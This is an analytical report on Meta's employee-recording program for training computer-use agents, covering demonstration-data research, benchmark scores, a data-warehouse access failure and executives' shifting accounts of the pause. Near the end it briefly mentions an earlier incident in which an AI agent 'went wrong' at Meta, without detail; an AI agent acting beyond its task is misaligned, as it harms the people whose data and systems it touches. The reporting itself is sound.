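None of this compares skilled people with less skilled ones, and the closest test of that comes from robotics. *The Relative Value of Demonstration Data* (Guo, Ren and colleagues, 2026) uses robomimic, an older collection of demonstrations in which people steered a simulated robot arm by remote control. Robomimic's makers had labeled two experienced operators "Better" and two inexperienced ones "Worse", and had already found that robots learned more from the experienced pair. Guo and colleagues wanted to know how many demonstrations from inexperienced operators it takes to match one from an experienced operator.

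They trained behavior-cloning models on between 12 and 100 demonstrations and measured how often each could place a square nut on a rod. With a limit of 25 seconds, a model needed 1.55 times as many demonstrations from the inexperienced pair to succeed equally often. With 100 seconds, the ratio fell to 1.11. Most of the difference was in speed, because the robot learned to be slow from slow operators. Experience mattered more on a second task, moving a can between bins, where the ratio was 1.88 at 25 seconds and 1.61 at 100.

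The study had only four operators, and controlling a robot arm is very different from filling in an expense form. Zuckerberg spoke as if much smarter demonstrators would produce a dramatic gain, but in this study a clear difference in experience had the same effect as collecting between 10% more data and just under twice as much. A company with slightly better demonstrators could therefore lose its advantage to a rival that collected more data.

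A training set with half its demonstrations from each pair of operators needed 13% more demonstrations than the two groups' separate results would predict, and this excess did not shrink when the robot had more time. With 100 demonstrations and 100 seconds, the robot trained on the mixture succeeded 47% of the time, compared with 52% for the one trained only on inexperienced operators. One possible explanation is that people with different habits give a model conflicting examples. Gupta and colleagues suspected something similar when adding human recordings to a large set of AI recordings barely changed their results.

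If this also holds for office software, it is a reason not to record everyone. MCI covered engineers, administrators and contingent workers using many of the same applications. Meta could have filtered the recordings by job or quality before training, but then it would have had less reason to collect the ones it discarded.

#### The price of skill

Guo and colleagues also used their ratios to work out when inexperienced operators would be cheaper to hire. These operators took almost twice as long over each demonstration, so on the nut task with the 25-second limit, hiring them saved money only if they earned less than a third of experienced operators' hourly pay. Meta's employees cost far more than three times as much as contractors. Wang and colleagues spent about $20,000 on some 22,000 tasks, at roughly ten tasks an hour, which comes to about $9 an hour, while the median Meta employee costs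 about $194 an hour.

At those prices, an hour of an employee's demonstrations would have to be worth more than 20 hours of an annotator's. That might be true for work the annotator can't do at all. MCI avoided this extra cost by recording employees' ordinary work.

#### Skill, familiarity and intelligence

Two demonstrations can both complete a task but differ in how well they train a model. In one experiment in *Learning What vs. Learning How* (2026), two AI models solved the same 107 tasks, and every solution passed the same automatic check. The smaller model typically took 17 turns and once took 287, while the larger one typically took four. Training a model on the longer solutions lowered its score on a separate test by 11.0 points, from 63.5 to 52.5, while training on the shorter ones raised it by 6.7 points. This supports the idea that good demonstrators matter, although the two models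 probably differed in more than how direct they were.

A person can also be skilled at a task without being good at demonstrating it. *Training Humans to Teach Robots* (2026) points out that people rely on sight, touch and self-correction, which the robot may lack. The study therefore looks at training novices to demonstrate in ways that suit the robot. An engineer may type a file path from memory quickly and correctly, but a model can't learn where the path came from by watching her type it.

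Wang and colleagues lend Zuckerberg some support by conceding that their annotators may not have known the most effective way to do a task, such as using shortcuts or writing a script. In AgentNet, keyboard shortcuts made up only about 2% of actions, and clicks about 60%. In its April memo, Meta had named shortcuts as a weakness of its models, and the company's engineers probably use them constantly. But using shortcuts is a matter of practice, and an annotator with a list of them could demonstrate them too.

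Robomimic's labels were about experience, and the crowdworkers in the MolmoWeb study got lost because they didn't know the websites. To test Zuckerberg's claim about "really smart people," researchers would have to compare people who had equal practice with the software but differed in measured intelligence, and see whose recordings trained the better model. Intelligence might well matter for hard programming problems, where practice alone doesn't produce a solution. But his "basic insight and hypothesis" remains unproven, and the evidence for it comes mostly from studies of other things, such as experience.

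### Other ways to get the data

Meta's most obvious alternative to recording its staff was to pay people who agreed to be recorded. The 634 annotators who recorded their computer use for AgentNet were students, crowdworkers and employees of data companies. They signed consent forms and could review each recording before uploading it. The team accepted that this would leave out people who understood the risks and declined. The work took six months, and by an AI model's estimate only 13% of the tasks needed professional knowledge, so this approach is better at capturing ordinary computer use than expert work.

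Companies can also buy finished work. OpenAI's contractors, reached through the data firm Handshake AI, were told to remove confidential material before uploading their old files, according to Roytburg. A model can learn from a finished spreadsheet what good work looks like, but little about how the person made it. The Next Web's *Meta is installing tracking software on employees’ computers* describes Meta's method as more systematic and automated by comparison. Meta's method also made it much harder for people to remove confidential material first.

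AI models can now generate demonstrations cheaply. *Fara-1.5* (2026) calls human demonstrations slow and expensive and puts an earlier system's cost at roughly $1 for each task it completed and checked on live websites. The main advantage is speed, since AgentNet's human demonstrations cost only about $1.40 a task, including the written reasoning. But the earlier system worked only on the open web, so its demonstrations didn't show what happens after a successful login, how a purchase is confirmed or how a message gets sent. The researchers built imitation websites to fill the gap. MCI recorded real activity of this kind, which made its data both valuable and dangerous to hold.

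Synthetic data has worked even for specialized software, where experts might seem necessary. *OS-Wizard* (2026) collected 10,919 demonstrations by having agents explore scientific applications with the help of written knowledge about them. Training on these raised a model's success rate on ScienceBoard, a test of scientific software use, from 5.9% to 64.1%, compared with a reported human score of 59.8%. This is probably the hardest result to reconcile with the view that models now improve mainly by watching very capable people.

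Reinforcement learning can train a model without a demonstrator. The model attempts a task many times, a program checks each result, and training makes the successful actions more likely. A model can exceed human performance this way because it isn't copying anyone. *CUA-Lite* (Zhou, Zhang et al., 2026) assembled more than 30,000 computer tasks that a program can check, and found that both reinforcement learning and training on stored demonstrations improved open models. The two methods also complement each other, since a model that never succeeds has no successful actions to reinforce. *Physical AI* notes that models trained on human demonstrations solved some of robomimic's tasks that the reinforcement-learning methods in the same comparison could not.

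Coding, the example Zuckerberg chose, suits reinforcement learning unusually well because automated tests can check whether the code works. Recordings of experts should be more useful for work that can't be checked automatically, such as writing a design document or deciding what to build. But much of that work happens in people's heads and in meetings, where MCI would not have recorded it.

Meta might also have needed far fewer recordings. *Work2Skill* (2026) turned 350 curated demonstrations into written procedures that agents can read before starting a task. A few hundred willing employees could have supplied that many in a morning. Written procedures won't give a model a general ability to program, but they might be enough to teach it how to file expenses at Meta.

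### Current scores and Meta's new agents

Models have become much better at basic computer use since Wang and colleagues reached 45.0% in 2025. Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026), which copies the official results for the corrected OSWorld test, listed Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 at 86.0% in August and the top system at 90.2%. The usual figure for people is 72.4%, according to the aggregator gentic.news. The leading models have largely overcome any trouble with dropdown menus that Meta's models had in April.

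Long professional tasks are harder. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026) introduced a test of such tasks, in which agents work across several applications on realistic documents. Its 108 tasks typically take people about 1.6 hours each, according to *LongHorizon-Harness* (2026). On Yutori's *OSWorld 2.0 Leaderboard*, Claude Fable 5.1 scores 77.9%, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra 72.6% and Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 66.9%.

These scores give credit for partly finished work. Steel.dev, which tracks the same test, reports that Fable 5.1 fully completed only 41.7% of tasks, and warns that Anthropic had modified some of the tasks and the grading. Agents are still unreliable at jobs that take a person an hour or two. Recordings of employees at work contain many such jobs, but most public datasets contain very few. The expert demonstrations in CUA-Suite, for example, average about 20 seconds each. If MCI data had an advantage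 over public datasets, it was probably that it included more of these long jobs.

Meta kept releasing agents after it paused the program. On 9 July, 17 days after the pause, Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark 1.1* (2026) announced "major gains in tool and computer use". Version 1.3 followed on 2 September. Wang, the head of Superintelligence Labs, said its improvements would help with personal agents, according to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse Spark 1.3 as personal agent work continues* (2026). On 8 September the company launched Muse, an agent for the general public that works on its own virtual computer, as Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026) reported. On 12 October it introduced its most capable models so far, Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full. No outlet had reported a restart of MCI by early December.

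Meta evidently did not need a continuing supply of employee recordings to release a computer-use agent, but it may still have needed the ones it collected before the pause. MCI had already run for two months. If it had recorded 30,000 people for five hours on each of 40 working days, Meta would have had 6 million hours, more than half the size of Standard Intelligence's video collection. Meta could have trained on some of this before the pause, and Muse Spark 1.1 came out so soon afterwards that much of the work on it must have overlapped with the program.

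The scores don't settle the matter either. Muse Spark 1.3 trails the best models from Anthropic and OpenAI on long tasks. Meta's smaller open model, Muse Glimmer, scores 65.9% on OSWorld-Verified, against 75.6% for Qwen3.6-27B, a Chinese model of similar size, according to figures published by Hugging Face. These results could mean that Meta fell short because it lost the MCI data, or that two months of recordings had done little good. Meta could find out by training the same model with and without the recordings, but no such comparison is public.

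## How the collected data became readable across the company

Meta's researchers had to cut up and rewrite the raw MCI recordings before a model could learn from them, which created new versions of the data. Bosworth later traced the exposure to one of these versions, which a researcher had put in the wrong place.

Three news organizations reconstructed the events from internal material. Business Insider obtained screenshots of employees' discussions, Reuters reviewed the incident documentation, and WIRED reported an engineer's warning and the executives' replies. Other outlets mostly repeated their reporting, sometimes with mistakes.

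### From the first patch to the second warning

Kasriel told staff that Meta discovered the problem on Thursday 18 June and addressed it within four hours, according to eWeek. The fix failed, and on Monday 22 June an engineer posted a security notice warning that everyone at the company could still open databases of MCI data, Outlook Business reports. The engineer said 45,000 Hive tables were affected, according to the news site AskFuzz's summary of WIRED's report.

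Reuters' Paul and Singh reported that an employee also filed a SEV, Meta's internal report of a serious incident. The employee may have been the same engineer, but this is unclear from the coverage. Meta restricted access further and announced the pause that Monday.

Reports of the failed patch differ. eWeek writes that it "did not hold", which suggests it worked for a while, but Outlook Business writes that it never locked down access. If it worked briefly, something must have reopened the tables, perhaps a scheduled program that rebuilt them with their old settings. If it never worked, the data stayed open for up to four days after Meta thought it had solved the problem. Meta has not said which happened or when the exposure began. It can't have begun much before 21 April, when Meta announced the program, so the tables were open for at most about two months.

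Meta kept recording during those four days. A source told Paul and Singh that the tool was still running on Monday afternoon, and a Meta spokesperson said that turning it off for everyone would take time. Meta had just found that its access controls were faulty, yet it seems to have kept collecting data before confirming the fix. Leaving the tool on over the weekend made sense if the company believed the patch had worked.

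### Hive tables and access settings

A Hive table is like an enormous spreadsheet. One row might record that an employee typed a question into Metamate at 10:14 on a Tuesday, with separate columns for the time, the app and the text. Engineers at Facebook (now Meta) built Hive to search collections of data too large for one machine.

Meta's data warehouse, its main store of data for analysis, contains millions of these tables, according to Meta's overview of its internal tools. The 45,000 in the notice were therefore at most slightly more than 2% of the total. Ynetnews' *Meta’s AI employee surveillance backfires, exposing workers’ sensitive data* mistakes the 45,000 for the size of all Meta's database systems. The figure is also a poor measure of how much information was open, because one table can hold ten rows and another ten billion.

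Each table in the warehouse should have an access control list of the people, groups and programs allowed to read it. If the list for a table of keystrokes contains only five engineers, the warehouse should reject a search by anyone else. But anyone at Meta can search the table if its list includes a group called "all employees", which after the May layoffs meant roughly 70,000 people worldwide.

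In an engineering post on warehouse access, Meta (2025) describes arranging its millions of tables in a hierarchy, with individual tables at the lowest level. This makes it easier to manage access to many tables together. It may also explain how one mistake could open 45,000 of them, because an employee who sets the wrong permission on a large branch could expose everything under it. Meta's engineers acknowledged in the same post that access was becoming harder to manage as the warehouse grew.

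Encryption probably would not have prevented this. Reuters had reported in May that MCI stored data unencrypted, but a data warehouse normally decrypts a table for anyone on the access list. Encryption mainly protects against people who get the files some other way, such as by stealing a disk.

### How a copy escapes the limits on the original

Access limits normally belong to a table, not to the information inside it. A researcher preparing training data could get around them without meaning to:

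1. MCI stores its recordings in a table that only five engineers can read.
2. One of the five runs a program that picks out every question employees typed to an AI assistant and rewrites them as training examples.
3. The program saves the examples in a new table, in a part of the warehouse that the whole company can read.
4. The new table takes its access settings from its new location. The original is still locked, but any employee can now read the questions.

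*View Security as the Basis*, a research paper on data warehouses, describes the underlying problem. Administrators manage a warehouse's permissions separately from the policies on the original data sources, which leads to inconsistencies and slow responses to change. The paper proposes deriving a new table's permissions from those of its source tables. Under that rule, the examples in step 3 would have stayed closed to most employees unless someone deliberately opened them.

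Bosworth, Meta's CTO, told Nicholas Thompson, chief executive of The Atlantic, in an interview that a researcher "working downstream" had put the data "in a place it wasn't supposed to go". The Next Web's *Meta CTO says employee-tracking data landed ‘where it wasn’t supposed to go’* reports that the data had already been transformed by then. Bosworth called the data "quite secure" and said only a handful of people could reach it. Meta had given staff a similar assurance in an early June memo, which said that strict controls limited the raw data to a few engineers, as heise's *After protests* reports. Both statements could be true of the original recordings even if the transformed copy had no such protection.

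According to AskFuzz's summary of WIRED, he had given a somewhat different explanation in an internal memo, writing that the program had misconfigured access control lists and that Meta needed to find and analyze every point where people could reach the data. Both explanations could be true if the researcher saved the data somewhere with an access list that admitted everyone. But the memo suggests a fault in how Meta had set up the program, while the interview made the failure sound like one person's mistake.

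The memo's version seems more informative. Researchers often make copies of data, so a company that holds its employees' keystrokes should expect a researcher to eventually save one in the wrong folder. Bosworth had promised that the data would be "tightly controlled", but he later admitted to staff that the implementation had fallen short of the standards in MCI's privacy review, according to Landymore in *Meta’s Program That Spies on Every Employee’s Computer Just Blew Up*. MCI had apparently completed the review, as Bosworth told staff in April, but Meta then didn't do what it required.

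45,000 tables seems like a lot for one researcher's misplaced data. An automated program could easily produce that many, for example by writing a new table for each app every few hours. The count could also include unrelated tables under the same faulty setting, or copies other people made. Meta has not published a breakdown.

#### Meta's own tools for controlling copies

Two years earlier, Meta's engineers had described this kind of weakness in a post on privacy controls (Meta, 2024). They wrote that conventional checks at access points could not detect data transfers in real time, even when combined with records of where data had moved. Closing the gap with these tools would take laborious human audits. Meta's alternative was Policy Zones, which automatically controls data as programs process it.

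By the following year, Meta (2025) was using Policy Zones at scale in batch processing, the large scheduled jobs that build and update tables, to keep its privacy commitments to users of its apps. None of the coverage establishes whether the same controls applied to MCI's data, which came from employees. They might not have helped, because Policy Zones restrict the purposes for which programs can use data. The researcher was presumably preparing the data for AI training, the purpose Meta had announced, and the problem was that so many other people could read the result.

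Meta also had software for finding copies, which shows developers where data has traveled so that they can build privacy controls around it (Meta, 2025). The search Bosworth described in his memo could have started from a complete trace of the MCI data. The first patch failed, which may mean that Meta had no such trace on 18 June, or that it restricted access to some copies and missed others.

### What the tables contained

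The internal documentation that Paul and Singh reviewed listed these kinds of exposed data:

- AI prompts in full, along with transcriptions
- conversations that employees had held in private
- data about people and their performance
- ratings of sensitivity from 1 to 4, labeled "DSS"

Employees' prompts to AI systems can be revealing, since people paste in unfinished code, ask for help with awkward messages and describe problems they haven't raised with their manager. According to heise, Meta had said in the early June memo that it would summarize activities instead of recording the exact words people entered. The exposed data included full prompts, so either the prompts dated from before that change or the change didn't cover them.

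Meta had promised not to use MCI to judge anyone's performance. The recordings could still contain performance data, because if a manager wrote a review on a tracked laptop, MCI would capture it through both screen content and keystrokes. If the performance data came from such recordings, Meta could have kept its promise and still left an employee's review readable by everyone else at the company.

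Reuters did not explain the abbreviation DSS. The last item could mean that the ratings themselves were visible, which would be fairly harmless on its own, or that the tables held data from all four levels of sensitivity, including the highest, which would be much more serious. The second reading seems more likely, since an engineer describing a leak has more reason to record how sensitive the data is than to report that some labels were exposed.

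Bosworth's remark that the data was in a transformed state is therefore not very reassuring. Changing the format of a private conversation doesn't make it less private, and the documentation suggests that a good deal of readable text survived. However, the list Reuters published doesn't mention raw keystrokes or passwords, so Ynetnews goes further than that list when it writes that employees had free access to their colleagues' keystrokes and clicks.

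#### Tax and medical records

Several outlets reported that the exposed data included tax and medical records. The claim comes from one employee, who asked in the SEV discussion for a deeper investigation and wrote, "I have accessed both personal tax and medical information through my work computer". The employee added that thousands of colleagues had done the same, and that Meta had promised to protect the data and filter it aggressively.

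Quartz lists these records among the exposed material, citing the employee's account. Ynetnews includes medical and financial information in the leak without attribution. But the employee described opening the records on a work computer, not finding them in a Hive table. They could have leaked only if MCI recorded the app or website in question, the filters missed the information, and the researcher's version included it. That could have happened, particularly since the filters had let private conversations through, but eWeek notes that nobody has confirmed it.

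### The SEV 2 grade

Meta graded the incident SEV 2, NDTV reported, citing Business Insider. The scale runs from 0, the most serious, to 5, so SEV 2 is the third most serious grade. Ynetnews calls it the second-highest, which would be right if the scale began at 1.

The coverage does not give Meta's criteria for each grade. An incident can rank high because it affects many people, involves sensitive data or needs urgent attention, and the number alone doesn't distinguish between these reasons. The grade also doesn't show whether anyone misused the data, and Meta assigned it while still investigating.

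### Whether anyone read the data

People could have looked inside the open table, but that doesn't mean anyone did. Meta's spokesperson Tracy Clayton told Reuters that the company had "no indication at this time that any data was improperly accessed" by employees. Clayton said this on the day Meta announced the pause, before the investigation was finished, so it shows only that Meta had not found improper access by then.

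The word "improperly" is also ambiguous. Once a table is open to all staff, the warehouse treats every search of it as permitted. An employee might have come across a colleague's conversation while looking for something else, and Meta would have to decide whether that was improper. A program searching the warehouse for someone could also have read the tables without that person knowing.

One angry employee, whose post Business Insider quoted, also saw no evidence of "malicious access". That carries some weight coming from a critic, but an ordinary employee may not have been able to check who had searched 45,000 tables. Bosworth told Thompson that there was no breach and that Meta did not suspect foul play, but he was explaining how the data had ended up in the wrong place, not who had read it there.

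The best evidence would be the warehouse's access records, if Meta kept them for these tables. They could show which accounts opened the data, when, and how much they copied. Meta has released no such records.

#### No published review

No final review of the incident is public. AskFuzz reports that company sources described it as "closed", but The Next Web wrote, after Bosworth's interview came out, that the investigation was continuing. Both may be right, since engineers can close an incident once they have shut off access, while others investigate who used that access. In mid-September, Business Standard's *Meta tried to turn employee activity into AI data. The plan backfired* (2026) described the discovery and the continuing suspension but reported no findings from an investigation.

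Employees therefore still don't know how long the tables were open, whether their own data was in them or whether a colleague read it. Bosworth's account of the cause is plausible, but it comes from an executive who had vouched for the program, and nobody outside Meta has been able to check it.

### The petitioners' warnings

Employees had predicted much of this. The *Petition Against Meta's Model Capability Initiative* lists "breaches and unauthorized disclosure" among the risks of collecting the data. There is no sign of a breach by outsiders, but leaving private conversations open to the whole company fits the ordinary meaning of "unauthorized disclosure." The March leak that employees had cited was a good precedent because it also exposed information to people inside Meta who should not have seen it, without anyone breaking in.

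Their prediction that MCI would inevitably capture Social Security numbers and health information is hard to doubt, given how much MCI recorded, but it remains unconfirmed, and neither type of data appears in the list Reuters published. A former employee involved in the earlier opposition called the lapse "a mess" and said workers had warned leadership about risks to customers' data as well as their own, according to eWeek. Nobody has reported that customers' data was in the open tables, though employees who handle it would have had it on their screens.

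## Who paused the program and how Meta's leaders explained it

No published report names the person who decided to pause MCI. Meta spokesman Tracy Clayton announced the pause to reporters on Monday 22 June. Stephane Kasriel, the vice president who had written the memo on the June concessions, told employees about it later that day. Neither is reported to have mentioned Zuckerberg.

### Reporters heard before employees did

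Meta's public position changed within hours. In the first version of WIRED's *Meta Exposed Data Internally From Its Controversial Employee-Tracking Program*, Clayton confirmed only that the company was investigating. He said Meta had designed the program carefully and had no indication of improper access. As WIRED was publishing the story, he added that Meta was pausing the program indefinitely. His new statement repeated the old one almost word for word and added "we're pausing it while we investigate" at the end.

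WIRED marked its updated version 6:25 Eastern time, presumably in the evening, which would be mid-afternoon at Meta's California headquarters. Paul and Singh report that Business Insider had the news first. *Meta pauses an AI training program that tracks employees' keystrokes* (Rollet and Dixit, 2026) quotes a Meta spokesperson giving the same statement. Clayton also emailed it to HR Brew, the trade publication that ran *Meta's employee tracking AI tool put on hold after exposing sensitive data*.

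Employees heard about the pause from Kasriel late on Monday, several hours after Meta had told WIRED. An early version of WIRED's story cites two people familiar with the matter for this order of events, while the final version states it as fact. In the meantime, the tool kept running on people's laptops, which a few workers said had confused them.

The week before, Bosworth had apologized to staff for the company's "atrocious" communication about its AI reorganization and promised to be clearer. On Monday, Meta could have sent its short statement to employees and reporters at the same time, though it may have been in a hurry because reporters already had screenshots of the leak.

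### Zuckerberg's part in the decision

Business Insider, Reuters and WIRED, whose reporters saw internal material, describe no order from Zuckerberg to pause the program and do not quote him on the pause. The IBTimes UK headline said he stopped it himself. Bianews' *Meta暂停监控训练员工键盘鼠标行为* (2026), a Chinese summary of the Guardian's report, could give the same impression by saying "Mark Zuckerberg's Meta" suspended the program, but the phrase only identifies the company.

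Zuckerberg may well have approved the pause. He had defended the program in person less than eight weeks earlier, and it would be a little odd for a vice president to pause it without asking him. But Kasriel or Bosworth may have had the authority to switch off a tool whose data had leaked. No one has reported that Zuckerberg made the decision himself, though he is responsible for it as head of the company.

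The program's opponents held Zuckerberg responsible for it. After the June concessions, they wrote that they would keep demanding that "Mark and his leadership team" scrap MCI "entirely, immediately, forever", Business Standard reports.

#### The 12 June memo

Zuckerberg addressed employees twice around this time about the wider reorganization. On 12 June, ten days before the pause, Paul and Babu reported in *Zuckerberg says Meta made 'mistakes' in AI workforce shift* that he had sent staff a memo admitting that "we've made mistakes and will almost certainly make more".

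He was referring to mistakes in how Meta had moved its workforce toward AI. He repeated that he expected no more company-wide layoffs in 2026 and said Meta would try to find new roles for people it had reassigned to train AI models. He also planned to scale back how many people managers oversee, which had reportedly reached 50 each in the Applied AI unit. Meta would increase budgets for offsites and hold a hackathon in July. The Reuters report on the memo does not mention MCI.

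#### The 2 July town hall

Ten days after the pause, Zuckerberg told an internal town hall that the reorganization had not been as "clean" as it could have been and that executives had misjudged its timing. Reuters heard a recording of the meeting. Paul and Rozen quote him saying that development of AI agents over at least the previous four months "hasn't really accelerated in the way that we expected". He said that when the planning began in January and February, his "top people" worried that Meta would adapt too slowly, and executives were "super optimistic" about tools such as Anthropic's Claude Code.

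Zuckerberg still thought the long-term trends matched the basic shape of the reorganization, according to Newsquawk's *Meta (META) CEO Zuckerberg says in internal town hall that AI agent*, a list of Reuters headlines from the meeting. He expected Meta to see more of the benefits of its AI spending within three to six months.

In the published remarks, Zuckerberg did not link the slow progress on agents to MCI. The comments Reuters reported on the tracking software at that meeting came from Bosworth. Meta was recording employees in order to build agents, but slow progress could just as easily be a reason to record more people as a reason to stop.

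### The explanations in order

Meta's leaders gave five explanations in ten days, some of the leak and some of the pause:

| Date | Speaker and audience | Explanation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 22 June | Bosworth, replying to employees in an internal post | MCI's implementation fell short of the standards in its privacy review |
| 22 June | Clayton, to reporters | Meta designed the program carefully and is pausing it while it investigates |
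| Late on 22 June | Kasriel, to employees | Meta found the problem on 18 June, but its first fix failed |
| Late June, released in July | Bosworth, interviewed by Nicholas Thompson | A researcher put data in the wrong place, and Meta is "locking the whole thing down" until it knows what happened |
| 2 July | Bosworth, to employees at the town hall | The tool went through privacy, legal and other reviews before launch |

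Bosworth's post came before the pause, because WIRED described it in an earlier version of its story, in which Clayton did not mention a pause. Bosworth was therefore explaining the leak, and he may not have known yet that a pause was coming.

Clayton, Bosworth and Kasriel agreed on the reason for the pause but differed in how much they admitted. Clayton told reporters that Meta was pausing the program to investigate, and Bosworth told Thompson much the same thing. Kasriel added that MCI would stay off until Meta was confident in its data protection.

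Clayton acknowledged no fault, although Bosworth, the chief technology officer, had admitted a failure to employees earlier the same day. Both statements could be true, because a company can design a program carefully and then run it carelessly, but anyone who saw only Clayton's would not have known about Bosworth's admission.

Kasriel's wording was also rather mild. He told staff that "some MCI-derived data" had become accessible to more people than intended, which was accurate but left out that every employee had access.

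Bosworth was also more open about how much Meta still had to find out. On the day Clayton told reporters there was no indication of improper access, Bosworth wrote to employees that the company needed to "track down every data access and understand it".

#### Passing a review and failing its standards

Bosworth told staff on 22 June that MCI had fallen short of its privacy review, and on 2 July that it had gone through privacy and other reviews before launch. Both statements can be true if the reviews covered Meta's plan for the program and Meta then failed to follow that plan.

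The reviewers could have approved MCI on the condition that only a few engineers could read the recordings or anything made from them. In that case, the researcher's misplaced copy would have broken the condition, but MCI would still have passed its review.

So Bosworth was probably telling the truth both times, but the review is not much of a defense. Employees had been asking on internal forums why Meta's privacy reviews hadn't prevented the leak. Saying that the reviews took place doesn't answer that question, because a review before launch can't show that anyone followed its conditions afterwards. Bosworth may have said more on 2 July, but Newsquawk gives his remark in one line, and Paul and Rozen leave it out of their longer article.

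The review itself may also have missed a fairly obvious risk. If its rules covered only the raw recordings, the researcher broke none of them by making a copy. Bosworth's admission suggests otherwise, since he blamed the implementation and not the standards, but Meta has not published the review, so outsiders can't check. WIRED also reported that Meta had begun having AI do some of its privacy and security reviews, though it was unclear whether AI contributed to this failure.

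Some of the earlier assurances are harder to defend. In his 2 June memo, quoted in Allwork.Space's *Meta scales back employee tracking plan after internal backlash* (2026), Kasriel wrote that "we remain confident in the privacy protections we put in place at launch". He was describing protections already in operation, but Bosworth conceded otherwise twenty days later.

Soon after the launch, Bosworth had made a similar claim, telling worried employees that MCI used the same protection standards, storage systems and access controls as Meta's other sensitive datasets. Meta has not said whether this was true. If it was, the kind of mistake that opened MCI's tables could presumably open those other datasets too. If MCI's controls were weaker, Bosworth had given employees false reassurance.

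#### A different reason for the opt-outs

In the Thompson interview, Bosworth also gave a new reason why Meta had loosened the program before the leak. He said MCI had been collecting too much of the same thing, and that "variance is far more important than a high volume." According to The Next Web, he said this was why Meta had expanded the opt-outs "a couple of weeks" after launch.

This doesn't match what Meta told employees at the time. Kasriel's memo came six weeks after the launch and gave employees' worries about personal data, battery life and control over the recording as the reasons. Bosworth also described an "infinite pause" that anyone could use at will, whereas Kasriel had allowed pauses of 30 minutes at a time. Bosworth may have meant that people could keep pressing the button, or Meta may have relaxed the limit by late June.

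Meta could have had both reasons. If its researchers had already concluded that they could do without some of the data, giving way to the protesters would have been easier. But Bosworth's version makes a concession to angry employees sound like a research decision, and he gave it only after the program had stopped.

### Whether the exposure or the backlash caused the pause

News organizations disagreed about the cause. Engadget's *Meta is 'pausing' employee tracking program after it let the whole company* attributes the pause to the leak and explicitly not to workers' displeasure, apparently based on Meta's own explanation. Bianews, summarizing the Guardian, cites both privacy problems and strong staff opposition. BBC's *Meta halts worker tracking for AI training due to privacy fears* notes that the pause followed weeks of protest, without saying the protest caused it.

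There is a good case for believing Meta's explanation. Employees had been protesting for two months, and nearly 2,000 had signed the petition by the time of the BBC's report, but they had won only a half-hour pause button and some exemptions. One employee told the BBC the button was "just an attempt at damage control". Paul and Rozen describe Meta's leaders as moderating parts of the reorganization without fundamentally changing course. Switching off the recording for everyone went much further, and Meta announced it on the day an engineer warned that the tables were open.

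But Meta had known about the exposure since Thursday and had kept recording. Even on Monday, Clayton at first confirmed only that there was an investigation. By then, according to sources quoted in the first version of the WIRED story, Meta had marked the incident as closed, so it apparently didn't need the pause to shut off access to the tables.

Criticism had been growing all day. One employee posted a picture from the sitcom *The Office* of a character with a sign reading "0 days since our last nonsense". Another wrote "I am incensed", in a post that Rollet and Dixit saw. Some asked whether everyone whose data might have leaked could attend the meeting about what went wrong. According to WIRED, Meta paused MCI after these comments had "poured into" the forums, and the decision shocked some staff.

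None of this proves that the criticism made Meta pause the program. On Monday the company learned that Thursday's fix had failed, which was a good reason to stop collecting data until it had checked everything else. The delay before Clayton mentioned a pause could be the time Meta took to decide. Meta was dealing with the failed fix, the height of the anger on the forums and the press inquiries on the same day, so the dates alone don't show how much each contributed to the pause.

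Meta most likely paused the program because of both the leak and opposition to the program itself. Nothing suggests that it would have switched MCI off in June without the leak. But if nobody had objected to the program, Meta would probably have corrected the permissions on the leaked tables and carried on, as it tried to do on 18 June.

Meta also had other reasons to pause the program. A consent decree with the US Federal Trade Commission, in force until 2040, requires the company to maintain processes to avoid breaches, according to WIRED. Current and former employees told WIRED that the requirements were inadequate and outdated. Rollet and Dixit list two other recent security incidents at Meta: the AI agent that went wrong in March and a chatbot flaw that let people hijack Instagram accounts. A second leak from MCI, after Meta had found its controls faulty, would have been very hard to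 explain. Still, none of the reports from that week mentions a regulator asking for the pause.

Meta may also have had little to lose by stopping at that point. Kasriel told staff that the company had "gathered sufficient data to assess the long-term value of the tool", Outlook Business reports. That is a weaker claim than having enough data to train a model, but it means Meta could keep evaluating MCI without recording more. If the new recordings were also as repetitive as Bosworth suggested, another month of them would have added little. Continuing the program would have prolonged a fight with a workforce whose morale Bosworth himself called "probably one of the worst it's ever been". This helps explain why Meta gave way within hours after holding out for two months, though not why it acted on that particular Monday.

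The backlash had a clearer effect on what Meta promised next. At the 2 July town hall, Bosworth said that if the program came back, it would be opt-in for employees. The leak alone doesn't explain that promise, because Meta could have fixed its access lists without asking employees for consent. Employees had been objecting since April that Meta was recording them without their consent.

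## What the pause covers and the conditions for restarting

Meta stopped recording its employees' computers, but it did not promise to delete the recordings it already had or to stop using them. Its statement to reporters was a single sentence, so most of the detail comes from leaked internal remarks.

| Activity | What happened | Status |
| --- | --- | --- |
| New MCI recording | Stopped, though not on every laptop at once | Stop confirmed by Meta; delay reported |
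| Stored recordings and copies | Meta restricted access | Restriction reported; any deletion unknown |
| Training on stored recordings | Bosworth said on 2 July that a review indicated no employee data had gone into AI training | Reported, but its scope is unclear; later use unknown |
| Data about staff outside the US | MCI never ran on their laptops, but it could capture messages they sent to US colleagues | Confirmed; what happened to stored messages is unknown |
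| Moving staff into AI-training work | Meta made it voluntary under a separate policy | Reported; not part of the pause |

### Recording on employees' laptops

Meta never said how long the pause would last. WIRED called it indefinite, and a spokesman told the BBC that the program was "on pause for now". Turner reports in *Meta Pauses AI Training Scheme Over Employee Data Access* that the company halted MCI while it investigated how it had stored and protected the information. Meta was therefore reconsidering how it kept the data, a narrower question than whether to record people at all.

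The recording stopped in stages. Some laptops were still running the tool on the afternoon of 22 June, after reporters had heard about the pause, and nobody has reported when the last one stopped. Some delay is normal because a sleeping laptop can't receive the instruction to turn the tool off.

It's also unclear whether Meta removed the software. In July The Next Web described the keystroke logging as "dormant". If the tool is still installed, Meta could presumably restart it by changing a setting, without another rollout.

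The pause probably didn't end all monitoring either. In May, an employee who had examined MCI's logs said that Meta had attached the tool to its existing data security software, though Meta disputed her conclusions. If she was right about that, the security software could have kept logging web addresses and copied text for its original purpose. Meta's statements about the pause don't mention that software, and Meta would be unlikely to turn it off just after finding a data leak.

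### The recordings Meta already had

Meta tightened access to the data after its first fix failed, but neither WIRED's report on the change nor Bosworth's interview with Thompson mentions deleting the data. The Next Web notes that Bosworth left open what Meta would do with the data it had gathered.

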